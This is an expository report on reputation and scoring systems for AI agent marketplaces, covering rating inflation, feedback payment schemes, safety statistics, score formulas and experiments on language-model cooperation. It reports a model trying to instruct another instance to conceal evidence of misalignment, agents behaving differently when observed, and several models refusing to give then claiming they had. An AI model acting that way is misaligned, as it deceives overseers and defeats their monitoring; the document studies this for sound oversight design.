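To find out whether the work had improved or employers had lowered their standards, the researchers looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were. For ten months the platform had also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor future employers could see. The private ratings fell over that period while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. The researchers also trained a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose, but much less than the actual ratings. By this estimate,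 more than half of the increase over six years was inflation, and the true share is higher if the comments were inflating too. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Many employers clearly knew they were being generous. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent gave four stars or more in public. Almost no employers said privately that they would rehire a worker but gave a low rating in public.

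One possible reason is fear of retaliation. On eBay, a seller could once respond to a negative rating by rating the buyer negatively. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found in laboratory experiments that changing how feedback flows between the two sides can make it more accurate. The labour market had already made such a change by hiding each party's rating until both had submitted one or 14 days had passed, so neither could rate in revenge. Its ratings still inflated, but fear of retaliation may have remained, because a worker could complain to the employer or refuse to help later.

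The platform then began to publish the private ratings, but only as averages over batches of employers, so that a worker could rarely tell who had given a bad one. Employers who had feared only retaliation therefore had little reason to change their ratings. Yet the ratings started to rise immediately, with little change in the written comments. It seems that employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. As bad ratings become scarcer, each one does more damage, which makes the next employer even more reluctant to give one.

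This is a problem for any system that uses scores to control access, because ratings become less honest as more depends on them. The effect may be weaker for AI agents. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out because those settings are less personal. Few people will feel sorry for a data-analysis agent, but some may feel sorry for its operator if the operator is a small firm that writes to apologise.

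Many clients give no rating. In the labour market 81.8 percent of employers left feedback, compared with half of buyers on eBay. Nosko and Tadelis argued that eBay buyers who left no rating were often disappointed, so they counted positive ratings as a share of all sales instead of rated sales. If two sellers have each made 100 sales without a complaint, and one has 80 positive ratings while the other has 50, both score 100 on eBay's measure but 80 and 50 on the alternative. A platform could avoid the problem by requiring software clients to rate every job, though it can't make them do so honestly.

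Price also distorts ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* models competition between an established firm and a newcomer when customers rate value for money. A low-quality newcomer can therefore collect good ratings by charging very little at first. An agent's operator could do this especially cheaply if each extra job costs only a few cents of computing.

Despite these distortions, ratings can still be informative to someone who knows how they are biased. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) models how buyers decide what feedback to give and fits the model to eBay data. After 25 transactions, the model could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. But this result comes from a calibrated model, and it concerns only the seller's type, which doesn't determine how the next job will go.

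### Cooperation and truthful reports

Cooperation is easiest to observe when the parties have written down what they owe each other. If an agent promised to deliver by Tuesday and to keep no copy of the data, a timestamp shows whether it delivered on time, but the client has no way to check whether it kept a copy. Even an obvious breach doesn't show why the agent broke its promise. It may have dropped the job for a better-paid one, which would be defection, or a database it needed may have been down.

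Clients also can't report harm that falls on somebody else. A thousand copies of an agent, all run by one operator, might query a public database so heavily that it slows down for everyone. The clients get their figures and are happy, but the database's other users never hired the agent, so they can't rate it. Whoever runs the database could spot the problem, but only if they can see that the copies share an operator. Similarly, two agents that conspire to overcharge a third party will probably give each other excellent ratings.

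When agents that trade with each other also rate each other, honest rating is itself a form of cooperation. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings warned that software agents might dominate online trade and would exploit any opportunity to gain by lying. They proposed paying for feedback in a way that makes honesty the most profitable choice, even though the platform never finds out what happened.

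Their longer paper, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), explains the method using a plumber as an example. Good plumbers satisfy 90 percent of their clients and bad ones satisfy 15 percent. Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her plumber, Bob, is good. After he does the job, she updates her opinion of him and her estimate of the probability that another client would be satisfied. That estimate is 0.87 if he did good work for her and 0.39 if he did bad work.

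The platform compares Alice's report with that of another client and pays her only if they match. It pays $1.54 for a matching positive report and $2.62 for a matching negative one. If the other client is honest, Alice can expect the following:

| What Alice saw | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

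Alice earns a dollar more by reporting honestly in either case. The payment for matching negative reports has to be larger because Alice started with a good opinion of Bob, so even after bad work she thinks there is a fair chance the other client was satisfied.

A dollar's advantage for honest reporting is enough only if Alice would gain less than a dollar by lying. An honest report costs the platform about $1.40 on average, and that cost grows in proportion to what she could gain by lying. If one of Bob's competitors offered her $50 for a bad review, the platform would have to pay about $70 per report to keep her honest. That might make sense for a contract worth thousands, but not for a small job.

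A bigger problem is that clients can earn more by colluding. If they all agree to always report bad work, each gets $2.62 every time. If they all agree to always report good work, each gets $1.54, which is still more than they would earn on average by reporting honestly.

Jurca and Faltings's remedy requires at least four reports on the same provider. With exactly four, the platform compares each report with the other three and makes the main payment only if exactly two of them agree with it. In the plumber example, that payment is $6.29 for a positive report and $12.37 for a negative one. Unanimous reports earn nothing, while a lone dissenter gets a token amount, so anyone in a pact to give the same report gains by breaking it. The scheme relies on even good plumbers occasionally disappointing someone, which makes perfect agreement suspicious. With these payments, an honest report costs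 the platform about $1.82 on average. Under a weaker version, which costs about $1.30, reporters can still sustain such a pact, but they earn slightly less than they would by reporting honestly.

Better-organised groups can still beat the scheme. If all the clients collude and can assign each other different roles, for example by choosing one to dissent, no payment rule makes honesty the only stable outcome. If they can also share the money, they will choose whichever reports pay the most in total, so the platform cannot use payments to ensure honesty. An operator that secretly controls every reviewer can do the same. If it controls only some of the reviewers and the others are honest, suitable payments can still make honesty its most profitable choice. A later section covers fabricated feedback in practice.

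The method also assumes that Bob treats all his clients alike. An operator might do careful work for large clients and cheat small ones. A small client who realises this will expect the other reports to be positive, so she would earn more by falsely reporting good work. Payments for matching reports therefore suit a provider whose failures are random, such as a weak model, much better than one who chooses which clients to cheat.

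Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, consider providers who can choose how hard to try. They suggest asking the provider whether the job went well before asking the client. If the provider admits that it went wrong, he refunds the client, who then gives no rating. If he claims success and the client complains, one of them must be lying. The platform can't tell which, so it marks the provider down and charges the client a small fine. The provider stays honest mainly because a cheated client may never come back.

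In one of their examples, a pizza costs 1 delivered and 1.2 at a restaurant, and is worth 2 to the client if it arrives hot. Proper delivery costs the pizzeria 0.8 and succeeds 99 percent of the time. Their formulas imply that honest delivery can be stable if the pizzeria values income from the client's next order at more than about 84 percent of the same income today. In some equilibria, the pizzeria cheats and the client tolerates it without reporting it. But in equilibria where neither side could do better without the other doing worse, at most 10 percent of reports are false.

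The same rule would suit work done by agents, because an operator could refund the client for an honest error instead of taking a bad mark. However, the rule depends on repeat clients, and reputation matters most when clients don't return.

### Why safety is hardest

Comparing clients' reports doesn't help much with safety. A client who discovers a data leak will expect all the others to report that the job went well, so a scheme that rewards matching reports would reward her for saying the same. Usually, though, the client discovers nothing. In the earlier example of a copy that duplicated records it didn't need, the client could still have received perfect figures. Someone could detect the problem only by checking the access logs and knowing which tables the job required.

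Safety records therefore consist mostly of tasks in which nothing bad seems to have happened. Statistics puts a limit on how much such a record can prove. Suppose every task has the same probability *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

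(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When a small trial produces no adverse events, medical researchers use an exact formula to calculate how high the true rate could still be, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. A common approximation, the rule of three, divides three by the number of trials to get the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. An agent with 300 clean tasks could therefore still cause incidents in up to 1 percent of its tasks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, or about 47,000 tasks if one incident occurs.

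A thousand copies of an agent could complete 30,000 tasks in an afternoon, so running that many is feasible. But an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 is less reassuring when an operator's agents do 10,000 tasks a day, since they could cause an incident every day. The tasks also have to be reasonably independent. If all 30,000 use the same template and database, they mostly repeat the same test.

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If auditors catch only one incident in ten, 30,000 apparently clean tasks show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, rather than below 1 in 10,000. The same problem affects incident reports from clients. *Missing data as data* compares surveys in two cities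 that both count zero burglaries, one answered by 99 percent of people and the other by only 10 percent. Only the first is good evidence that burglaries are rare.

A clean record on easy work also proves little about dangerous work. Drug-safety analysts apply the rule of three separately to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and a platform could do the same with classes of task. Suppose an agent has completed 30,000 clean tasks, and could have moved a client's money in 300 of them. For that kind of work, the upper bound is 1 in 100. If the agent had never been able to move money, its record would give no bound. A platform usually has the least evidence about the riskiest work, which is the work it most wants to decide about.

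The rule of three fails if an agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching, because the clean tasks then measure only its behaviour under observation. Adding more of them doesn't help. Current models may behave this way. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

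METR nevertheless found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and would also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

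Auditors rarely have that kind of access unless the developer grants it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

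A reputation system gives operators a reason to reduce the number of violations that auditors find. If that number drops after an operator changes its agent's configuration, the agent may be safer, or it may only be better at hiding what it does. To investigate, the platform can plant its own violations, such as by having a test agent copy a forbidden table, and count how many the auditors catch. This estimates the detection rate, but only for the kinds of violation the platform thought to plant.

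## How observations become a score

Suppose a platform has recorded the good and bad outcomes it could detect for each agent. The simplest score is the number of good outcomes divided by the total. An agent with 98 good jobs and 2 bad ones gets 0.98. An agent with three good jobs and no bad ones gets 1.00 and ranks higher, even though an agent that fails a fifth of its jobs would get three in a row right about half the time. An agent with no jobs has no score, because the total is zero.

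### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that avoids both problems. For *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones,

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one to every agent's record. It comes from probability theory and assumes that, before any jobs are observed, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each outcome then makes some rates more plausible and others less so, and the resulting curve is called a beta distribution. Its mean is the score, which is also the probability that the next job will go well.

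The agent with 98 good jobs and 2 bad ones now gets 99/102, or 0.97, and the one with three good jobs gets 4/5, or 0.80. A newcomer gets 0.50.

The arithmetic is simple enough for ordinary code to do instead of the language model. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents that repeatedly negotiate with each other use a version of this formula. After each episode, the model reads the transcript and reports how many good and bad things each counterpart did, citing the rounds that support its count. Code then computes the score. The model can still miscount, but anyone can check its count against the transcript.

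Some systems start newcomers at the community average instead of 0.50, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) does in a simulated labour market. The average is often a better prediction, but if 97 percent of jobs go well, a cheat could return under a new identity (whitewashing) and start again at 0.97.

### Why access needs a cautious estimate

The beta score still doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Jøsang and Ismail's example of seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.80, the same as a record of three good outcomes and none bad. The two records differ in the spread of their beta distributions. The last column below gives a lower confidence bound, the success rate that the agent's true rate exceeds with 95 percent probability.

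| Record | Average | Beta score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 good, 2 bad | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 good, 0 bad | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| No record | None | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A client choosing between two agents for a cheap job can reasonably compare their beta scores. An access threshold should use the lower bound instead, because admitting a bad agent to valuable work usually does more harm than making a good one wait. An agent needs eight clean jobs to reach a threshold of 0.90 on the beta score, and 28 to reach it on the lower bound.

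A simpler version subtracts one or more standard deviations from the score. The standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3)), where *m* is the score and *n* is the number of jobs. It is 0.017 for the agent with 100 jobs and 0.16 for the one with three.

The direction of the correction for uncertainty matters. *Darwinian Memory* (2026), a system that helps agents reuse old plans for operating software, estimates each plan's probability of failure and subtracts one standard deviation. This makes an untested plan look less risky than its estimate, so the agent is more willing to try it. That suits an agent that needs to explore, but a platform that used the same formula to control access would treat unfamiliar agents as less risky than it had estimated.

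Cairn, a working service that lets agents rate tools, data sources and each other, handles small numbers of ratings differently. It computes a confidence value *n*/(*n* + 3) and pulls the beta score towards 0.5 when confidence is low (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). Ignoring the age of the ratings, the agent with 100 jobs would get 0.96 and the one with three would get 0.65. The worst possible single rating lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.458. Cairn also reports the confidence value beside the score, because otherwise an unrated agent would look the same as a mediocre one.

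### How much of the past to keep

The beta formula gives a job from two years ago the same weight as one from this morning. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the formula assumes each party has a fixed probability of success. An AI agent's probability can change suddenly if its operator edits the prompt.

Jøsang and Ismail solve this by making old evidence count for less. When a new outcome arrives, the platform multiplies *r* and *s* by a memory factor φ, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new outcome. With φ = 0.95, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, the one before that 0.9025, and so on. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − φ), which is 20, so the score is based on the equivalent of about 20 jobs at full weight. There is no sharp cut-off, and a job 20 places before the latest still has 36 percent of its original weight.

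Forgetting puts a ceiling on the score. An agent that has never failed ends up with *r* = 20 and *s* = 0, which gives 21/22, or 0.955. If it then defects once, *r* falls to 19 and *s* rises to 1:

(19 + 1) / (19 + 1 + 2) = 0.909

That is a small drop for a deliberate fraud. A platform can give a defection more weight by counting it several times. Counting it ten times makes *s* equal to 10 and lowers the score to 20/31, or 0.645. A later section covers how long the agent then takes to recover. The multiplier requires reliable evidence of intent, because an honest error that the platform mistakes for a defection lowers the agent's score just as much.

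The choice of φ determines how the score goes wrong. The next table covers agents with long clean records that suddenly start failing every job. Without forgetting (φ = 1), the length of the record matters, so the last row assumes 1,000 clean jobs.

| φ | Score with a clean record | Score after one bad job | Bad jobs in a row before the score falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 2 |
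| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,001 |

Slow forgetting protects an agent that used to be good, so an operator that swaps in a cheaper model behind a well-rated account can deliver bad work for a long time before the score shows it. With fast forgetting, the score reflects the change at once, but it also reacts to every accident, and the effect of a real defection soon fades. If an agent makes an honest error in exactly one job out of every 20, its score with φ = 0.95 swings between 0.88 and 0.93 although its behaviour never changes, so a threshold of 0.90 would repeatedly admit and exclude it. With φ = 0.99, the score stays between 0.936 and 0.946.

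Forgetting also limits how confident a platform can be. With φ = 0.95, the record never holds the equivalent of more than 20 jobs, so the lower bound can never rise above 0.867, even for a perfect agent. If the platform required a lower bound of 0.90, it would shut out every agent permanently. To use that threshold, it would need a φ of at least about 0.964.

Counting by tasks has another weakness when the workers are software. An agent that does a thousand jobs an hour finishes 20 in 72 seconds, so an operator could quickly bury a bad rating under trivial work. Cairn instead makes ratings fade with time, with a half-life of three days. Running more jobs doesn't make a bad rating fade faster, though many good ratings can still outweigh it.

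Because ratings fade with time, agents have to keep earning their reputation. Under Cairn's formulas, an agent with ten fresh perfect ratings scores 0.82, and after three idle days it scores 0.72. Fading also helps bad agents. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that turned bad after a good start lost most of their work once the system had identified them. Their bad ratings then faded, other agents hired them again, and the system had to identify them again.

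Those simulations also show that using reputation scores to exclude agents can prevent the system from gathering the evidence it needs. The system's ability to identify agents that always gave wrong answers was measured by F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every such agent and flags no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose them with a probability proportional to their reputation scores. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, F1 fell to 0.07, because they hired low-scoring agents too rarely to produce the ratings needed to identify the bad ones.

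### Weighting by the value of the job

In the scoring described so far, a $10 job counts as much as one worth thousands, and speed washing exploits this. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013) call it the value-imbalance problem in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*. If an agent completes 50 honest $10 jobs and then steals $2,000, its beta score with no forgetting and equal weights is still 51/53, or 0.96.

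Jøsang and Ismail let the weight of each outcome depend on the value of the transaction. If each $100 counts as one outcome, the 50 honest jobs add 5 to *r*, while the theft adds 20 to *s*. The score falls to 6/27, or 0.22.

Unfortunately, the same weighting makes one large honest job look like a long record. A successful job for $2,000 adds 20 to *r*, which gives a newcomer a score of 0.955 and a lower bound of 0.867. But that is still only one observation, and the client might be a friend of the operator. It seems better to let a job's value increase the weight of a bad outcome but to cap the weight of a good one.

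Gaur and colleagues propose a rule in which a deal's weight rises with its value but levels off. With their example settings, a deal worth 100 changes a score of 0.45 by 0.236, and a deal worth 2,500 changes it by 0.416, so a deal 25 times as large has less than twice the effect. Under the same formula, even a deal worth nothing would change the score by half the current score, so an agent could easily build a reputation on trivial work.

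### Whose ratings count

The platform also has to decide how much to trust the people or agents who supply ratings. In the Cairn simulations, agents that gave every honest peer the lowest possible rating did almost no harm while they were in a minority, but as they approached half of the population, the system began to condemn nearly all the honest agents. Jøsang and Ismail propose weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation, so a rating from someone with no record counts for nothing. This method requires a way to establish the raters' reputations.

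EigenTrust calculates everybody's reputation at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks where some members uploaded fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*). The example below applies it to three agents, A, B and C, that hire each other.

First, each agent counts its good deals with each other agent, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. A has had seven good deals and one bad one with B, which makes 6, and two good deals with C, which makes 2. B has had five good deals with A. It has had one good deal and four bad ones with C, which makes −3 and becomes 0. C has had one good deal each with A and B.

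Next, the system divides each agent's results by their total, so that no agent gains influence by handing out very large ratings. A gives 75 percent of its trust to B and 25 percent to C. B gives all of its trust to A, and C splits its trust equally.

Finally, every agent starts with a score of 1/3 and passes it on in these proportions. A receives all of B's 1/3 and half of C's, for a total of 0.50, while B gets 0.42 and C gets 0.08. The algorithm repeats this step with the new scores until they stop changing, at 0.47 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.12 for C. A good opinion from A then counts about four times as much as one from C.

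Now suppose B and C conspire by each giving all its trust to the other. A still trusts them, but nobody trusts A, so A's score drops to zero in the first round. B's and C's scores then alternate between 0.58 and 0.42, so the calculation never settles.

To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose some pre-trusted members, such as the founders of the network. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to them, and only the rest follows the ratings. The results for the conspiracy, with *a* = 0.2, depend heavily on who these members are:

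| Pre-trusted member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which still trusts B and C | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| A, after both have cheated it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In the second row, A no longer trusts anyone, so the algorithm assigns A's trust to the pre-trusted member, which is A itself. In the third row, the conspirators win regardless of what A has experienced. Kamvar and colleagues say that the pre-trusted members are essential and must not include anyone from a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, but leave how to choose them to later research. In a market of AI agents, choosing them would mean deciding which operators or auditors everyone else has to trust.

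In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust worked well against malicious members who acted separately. Even when they made up most of the network, only about 10 percent of downloads were fake, mostly because of mistakes by honest members. But the algorithm assumes that members who provide good files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues consider an attack that exploits this assumption. One group provides only good files, then uses the reputation it earns to promote another group that provides only fakes. A later section covers attackers who create their own raters.

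EigenTrust scores are also hard to use with access thresholds. They always add up to 1, so B's 0.41 shows only how B compares with A and C, and all three could be excellent or poor. A newcomer and a known cheat both get a score of zero.

### Combining quality, cooperation and safety

Suppose the data-analysis agent has three separate records. It got all 98 of its checked jobs right, so its quality score is 99/100, or 0.99. It kept all 18 of its recorded agreements, which gives 19/20, or 0.95, for cooperation. An auditor looked at eight jobs and found that the agent had copied client tables without permission in three of them, so its safety score is 6/10, or 0.60.

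A platform could combine these in a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for cooperation and 0.2 for safety:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90

If the access threshold is 0.85, the agent gets in. If the platform instead sets separate minimums of 0.90 for quality, 0.90 for cooperation and 0.95 for safety, the agent stays out, however good its analysis is.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Safety would need a weight of more than a third to exclude this agent, but with a weight of 0.4, an agent with perfect safety could get in with scores of only 0.75 for quality and cooperation. A weighted sum always lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which is fine for speed and price but not for protecting client data.

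The main argument for a weighted sum is that everyone can understand it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) uses one because vendors who share a trust score have to agree on how to calculate it. Each tool starts at 100 and loses points for problems. In one example, a penalty of 60 for drift, with a weight of 0.3, takes off 18 points and leaves 82. But the weight also caps the deduction, so at a weight of 0.2 the worst possible breach would still leave a score of 80. Setting a separate minimum for each measure is at least as easy to explain, so transparency isn't a reason to prefer the sum.

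Two other proposals are meant to make violations harder to offset while keeping a single number. *AgentAudit* (2026) takes a weighted sum of ten scores out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. The cap would apply to a disastrous agent but not to the data-analysis agent, whose 0.60 (60 out of 100) is well above the cut-off. *GroundEval* (2026) multiplies an agent's score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the rate of violations. With violations in three jobs out of eight, the multiplier is 0.39, so the agent would fail. But with a violation in one job out of a hundred, the multiplier is 0.98, which barely lowers the score even if the violation was catastrophic.

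Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 percent would look good on any average. But their safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, and the highest severity is 1. An agent that causes a disaster in one job out of a hundred therefore scores 0.99 and would pass a minimum of 0.95. A platform needs a separate limit for the most serious violations, and that limit may have to be zero.

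Separate minimums have drawbacks too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which checks whether test results are credible, accepts a result only if it passes four separate checks, and it counts a missing verdict on some of them as a failure. If a sound result had a 95 percent chance of passing each of four independent checks, it would pass all four only 81 percent of the time. Strict minimums also require a lot of evidence. Even if the data-analysis agent had passed all eight audits, its lower bound for safety would be only 0.72, and it would need 58 clean audits to reach 0.95. Until auditing becomes cheap, a strict safety minimum will keep out many agents that have done nothing wrong.

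### Why totals favour incumbents

eBay's score was a net total, so it could grow without limit. Consider an established agent with 10,000 good jobs and 200 bad ones, and a newer one with 300 good jobs and no bad ones. Their totals are 9,800 and 300, but their beta scores are 0.980 and 0.997. If clients choose between them with probabilities proportional to the totals, the established agent gets 97 percent of the work. If they use the beta scores, it gets just under half. The established agent also has little to fear under the total, since one more bad job takes it from 9,800 to 9,799.

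A simulation by Wicks of a market for arbitration services found this kind of lock-in. One provider gained a lasting monopoly when reputation simply added up, but when a formula made the score level off, several providers kept competing and clients could still tell good ones from bad. The model is deliberately minimal, but its result fits earlier research on markets for human workers, which Lukac and Grow (2020) note in *Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets* found a winner-take-all tendency.

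Popularity can also be nearly unrelated to quality. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 of the most active agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' karma, the platform's measure of standing (*r* = 0.02). A second model gave largely similar ratings, though both models judged only the text of the comments.

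A bounded score can still reflect experience. With the lower confidence bound, an agent with 100 clean jobs gets 0.971, one with 1,000 gets 0.997 and one with 10,000 gets 0.9997. The first few hundred jobs raise the score noticeably, but after that an incumbent gains almost nothing from doing more.

A bounded score can still produce a monopoly if every client picks the top-scoring agent. EigenTrust scores never exceed 1, but when Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers and always chose the one with the highest score, one peer ended up with nearly all the requests it could answer. Which peer dominated varied between runs. When they chose peers with probabilities proportional to their scores, and reserved a 10 percent chance for peers with a score of zero, the busiest peer handled only 8 percent of requests. Both methods blocked fake files equally well. Few clients would accept a 10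 percent chance of getting an unknown agent for a job worth thousands, so a platform would have to try newcomers on cheap jobs.

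## Whether AI agents respond to reputation

Trying newcomers on cheap jobs shows a platform which agents are good, but it doesn't make any agent better. For that, something has to change when a score falls or is about to fall. There are four candidates:

| What changes | How | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, while it works | It knows that others will learn what it does and takes that into account | Its instructions have to mention the record and give it a reason to care |
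| The agent, through training | A developer rewards behaviour that earned good ratings, which alters the model's weights | Someone has to train the model on the results of its jobs |
| The operator | It loses income, so it repairs or withdraws the agent | The lost income has to exceed the cost of a repair |
| The market | Clients hire other agents | Clients have to read records and act on them |

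In the first three cases, reputation can deter misconduct, because whatever controls the agent's behaviour has a reason to avoid a bad score. In the fourth, reputation improves the average job only by shifting work away from bad agents, without making any agent behave better.

More clients are cheated if a reputation system only removes cheating agents than if it also deters cheating. Suppose clients need five bad jobs to recognise a cheating agent. A hundred cheating agents will do 500 bad jobs before they run out of clients, and if their operators can replace them for free, the next hundred will do 500 more.

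A reputation system can improve a platform's average results either by deterring agents from behaving badly or by removing the ones that do, so the averages alone don't show whether agents respond to reputation. Researchers can test for deterrence by giving the same agent the same choice with and without a public record.

### Telling an agent that others will know

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on eight language models. Their game resembles Nowak and Sigmund's. A donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. In one version, nobody else learns what the donor did. In the other, the recipient posts a permanent public message about it, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism.

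The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points and give it a discount factor γ, which sets how much future points are worth now. At γ = 0.99, a point in the next round is worth 0.99 points now, and at γ = 0.1 it is worth 0.1. A donor that refuses to give saves 1 point, but in the next round it will be a recipient and could lose 5. A good reputation is therefore worth keeping if 5γ is at least 1, or γ is at least 0.2.

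The table shows how often donors gave, in percent:

| Model | No messages, γ = 0.99 | Messages, γ = 0.1 | Messages, γ = 0.5 | Messages, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
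| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 50 | 62 | 60 |

The first two models behaved much as the theory predicts. They gave nothing when nobody would learn what they had done, and nothing or almost nothing when future payoffs counted for too little to make a reputation worth protecting. This is good evidence of deterrence. GPT-4o mini gave every time at γ = 0.1, where a selfish agent should refuse, so its generosity can't have come from correctly calculating what its reputation was worth.

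Deterrence also disappeared when the agents knew when the game would end. In a ten-round variant where both players chose at once, DeepSeek Reasoner cooperated 1 percent of the time and o4-mini 5 percent, even with public messages. An operator that plans to close an account next week similarly knows when that account's reputation will stop mattering.

Zhu and colleagues also built a small market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save 1 point per item by supplying low quality, and buyers could choose a customised product for 3 points or a standard one for 1. When buyers began to post public reviews, the share of high-quality goods from DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers rose from 11 to 99 percent, and buyers responded by choosing the customised product 95 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. Kimi's sellers also reached 99 percent, but their buyers chose the customised product only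 38 percent of the time. Those sellers averaged 0.76 points, compared with 1.05 before there were reviews, although both figures are uncertain. A real operator might not have kept supplying high quality without earning more from it.

The effect weakened in some models when donors could also post their own account of what they had done. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini still gave at least 94 percent of the time, but Qwen3's rate of giving fell from 69 percent to 0, Kimi's from 73 to 22 and LLaMA's from 94 to 15. All three often refused to give and then claimed they had. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust to this kind of lying, which is true for most of their models but not for these three.

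### Weaker effects in other experiments

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller open models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told some players that their choice would go on a public record for future opponents to see, and others that it was anonymous. The public record raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 3.9 points in the other two.

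The opponent's reputation made a much bigger difference. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with well-reputed opponents than with badly reputed ones, and the other models' rate was 37 points higher. These models were better at judging others by their records than at protecting their own, so reputation is better suited to removing bad agents than to deterring bad behaviour.

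One possible explanation is that the reasoning models often calculated only a single round's payoff in their written reasoning. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions for a repeated game, reminding the model that the best move in one round may not give the best total. With this reminder, the difference between how often Qwen3-8B cooperated with generous opponents and with exploitative ones grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. By changing one sentence in the prompt, an operator can therefore make an agent give more or less weight to future payoffs.

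The most discouraging results come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where reputation raised cooperation less than repeated play or contracts did. Different newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games against each other. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), they scored 7 with nothing added to encourage cooperation. Showing each player its partner's last three rounds raised the score to 32. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners, which in theory should help players tell justified refusals from cheating, gave a score of only 23. Playing repeatedly with the same partner gave 59, and contracts with binding payments gave 80.

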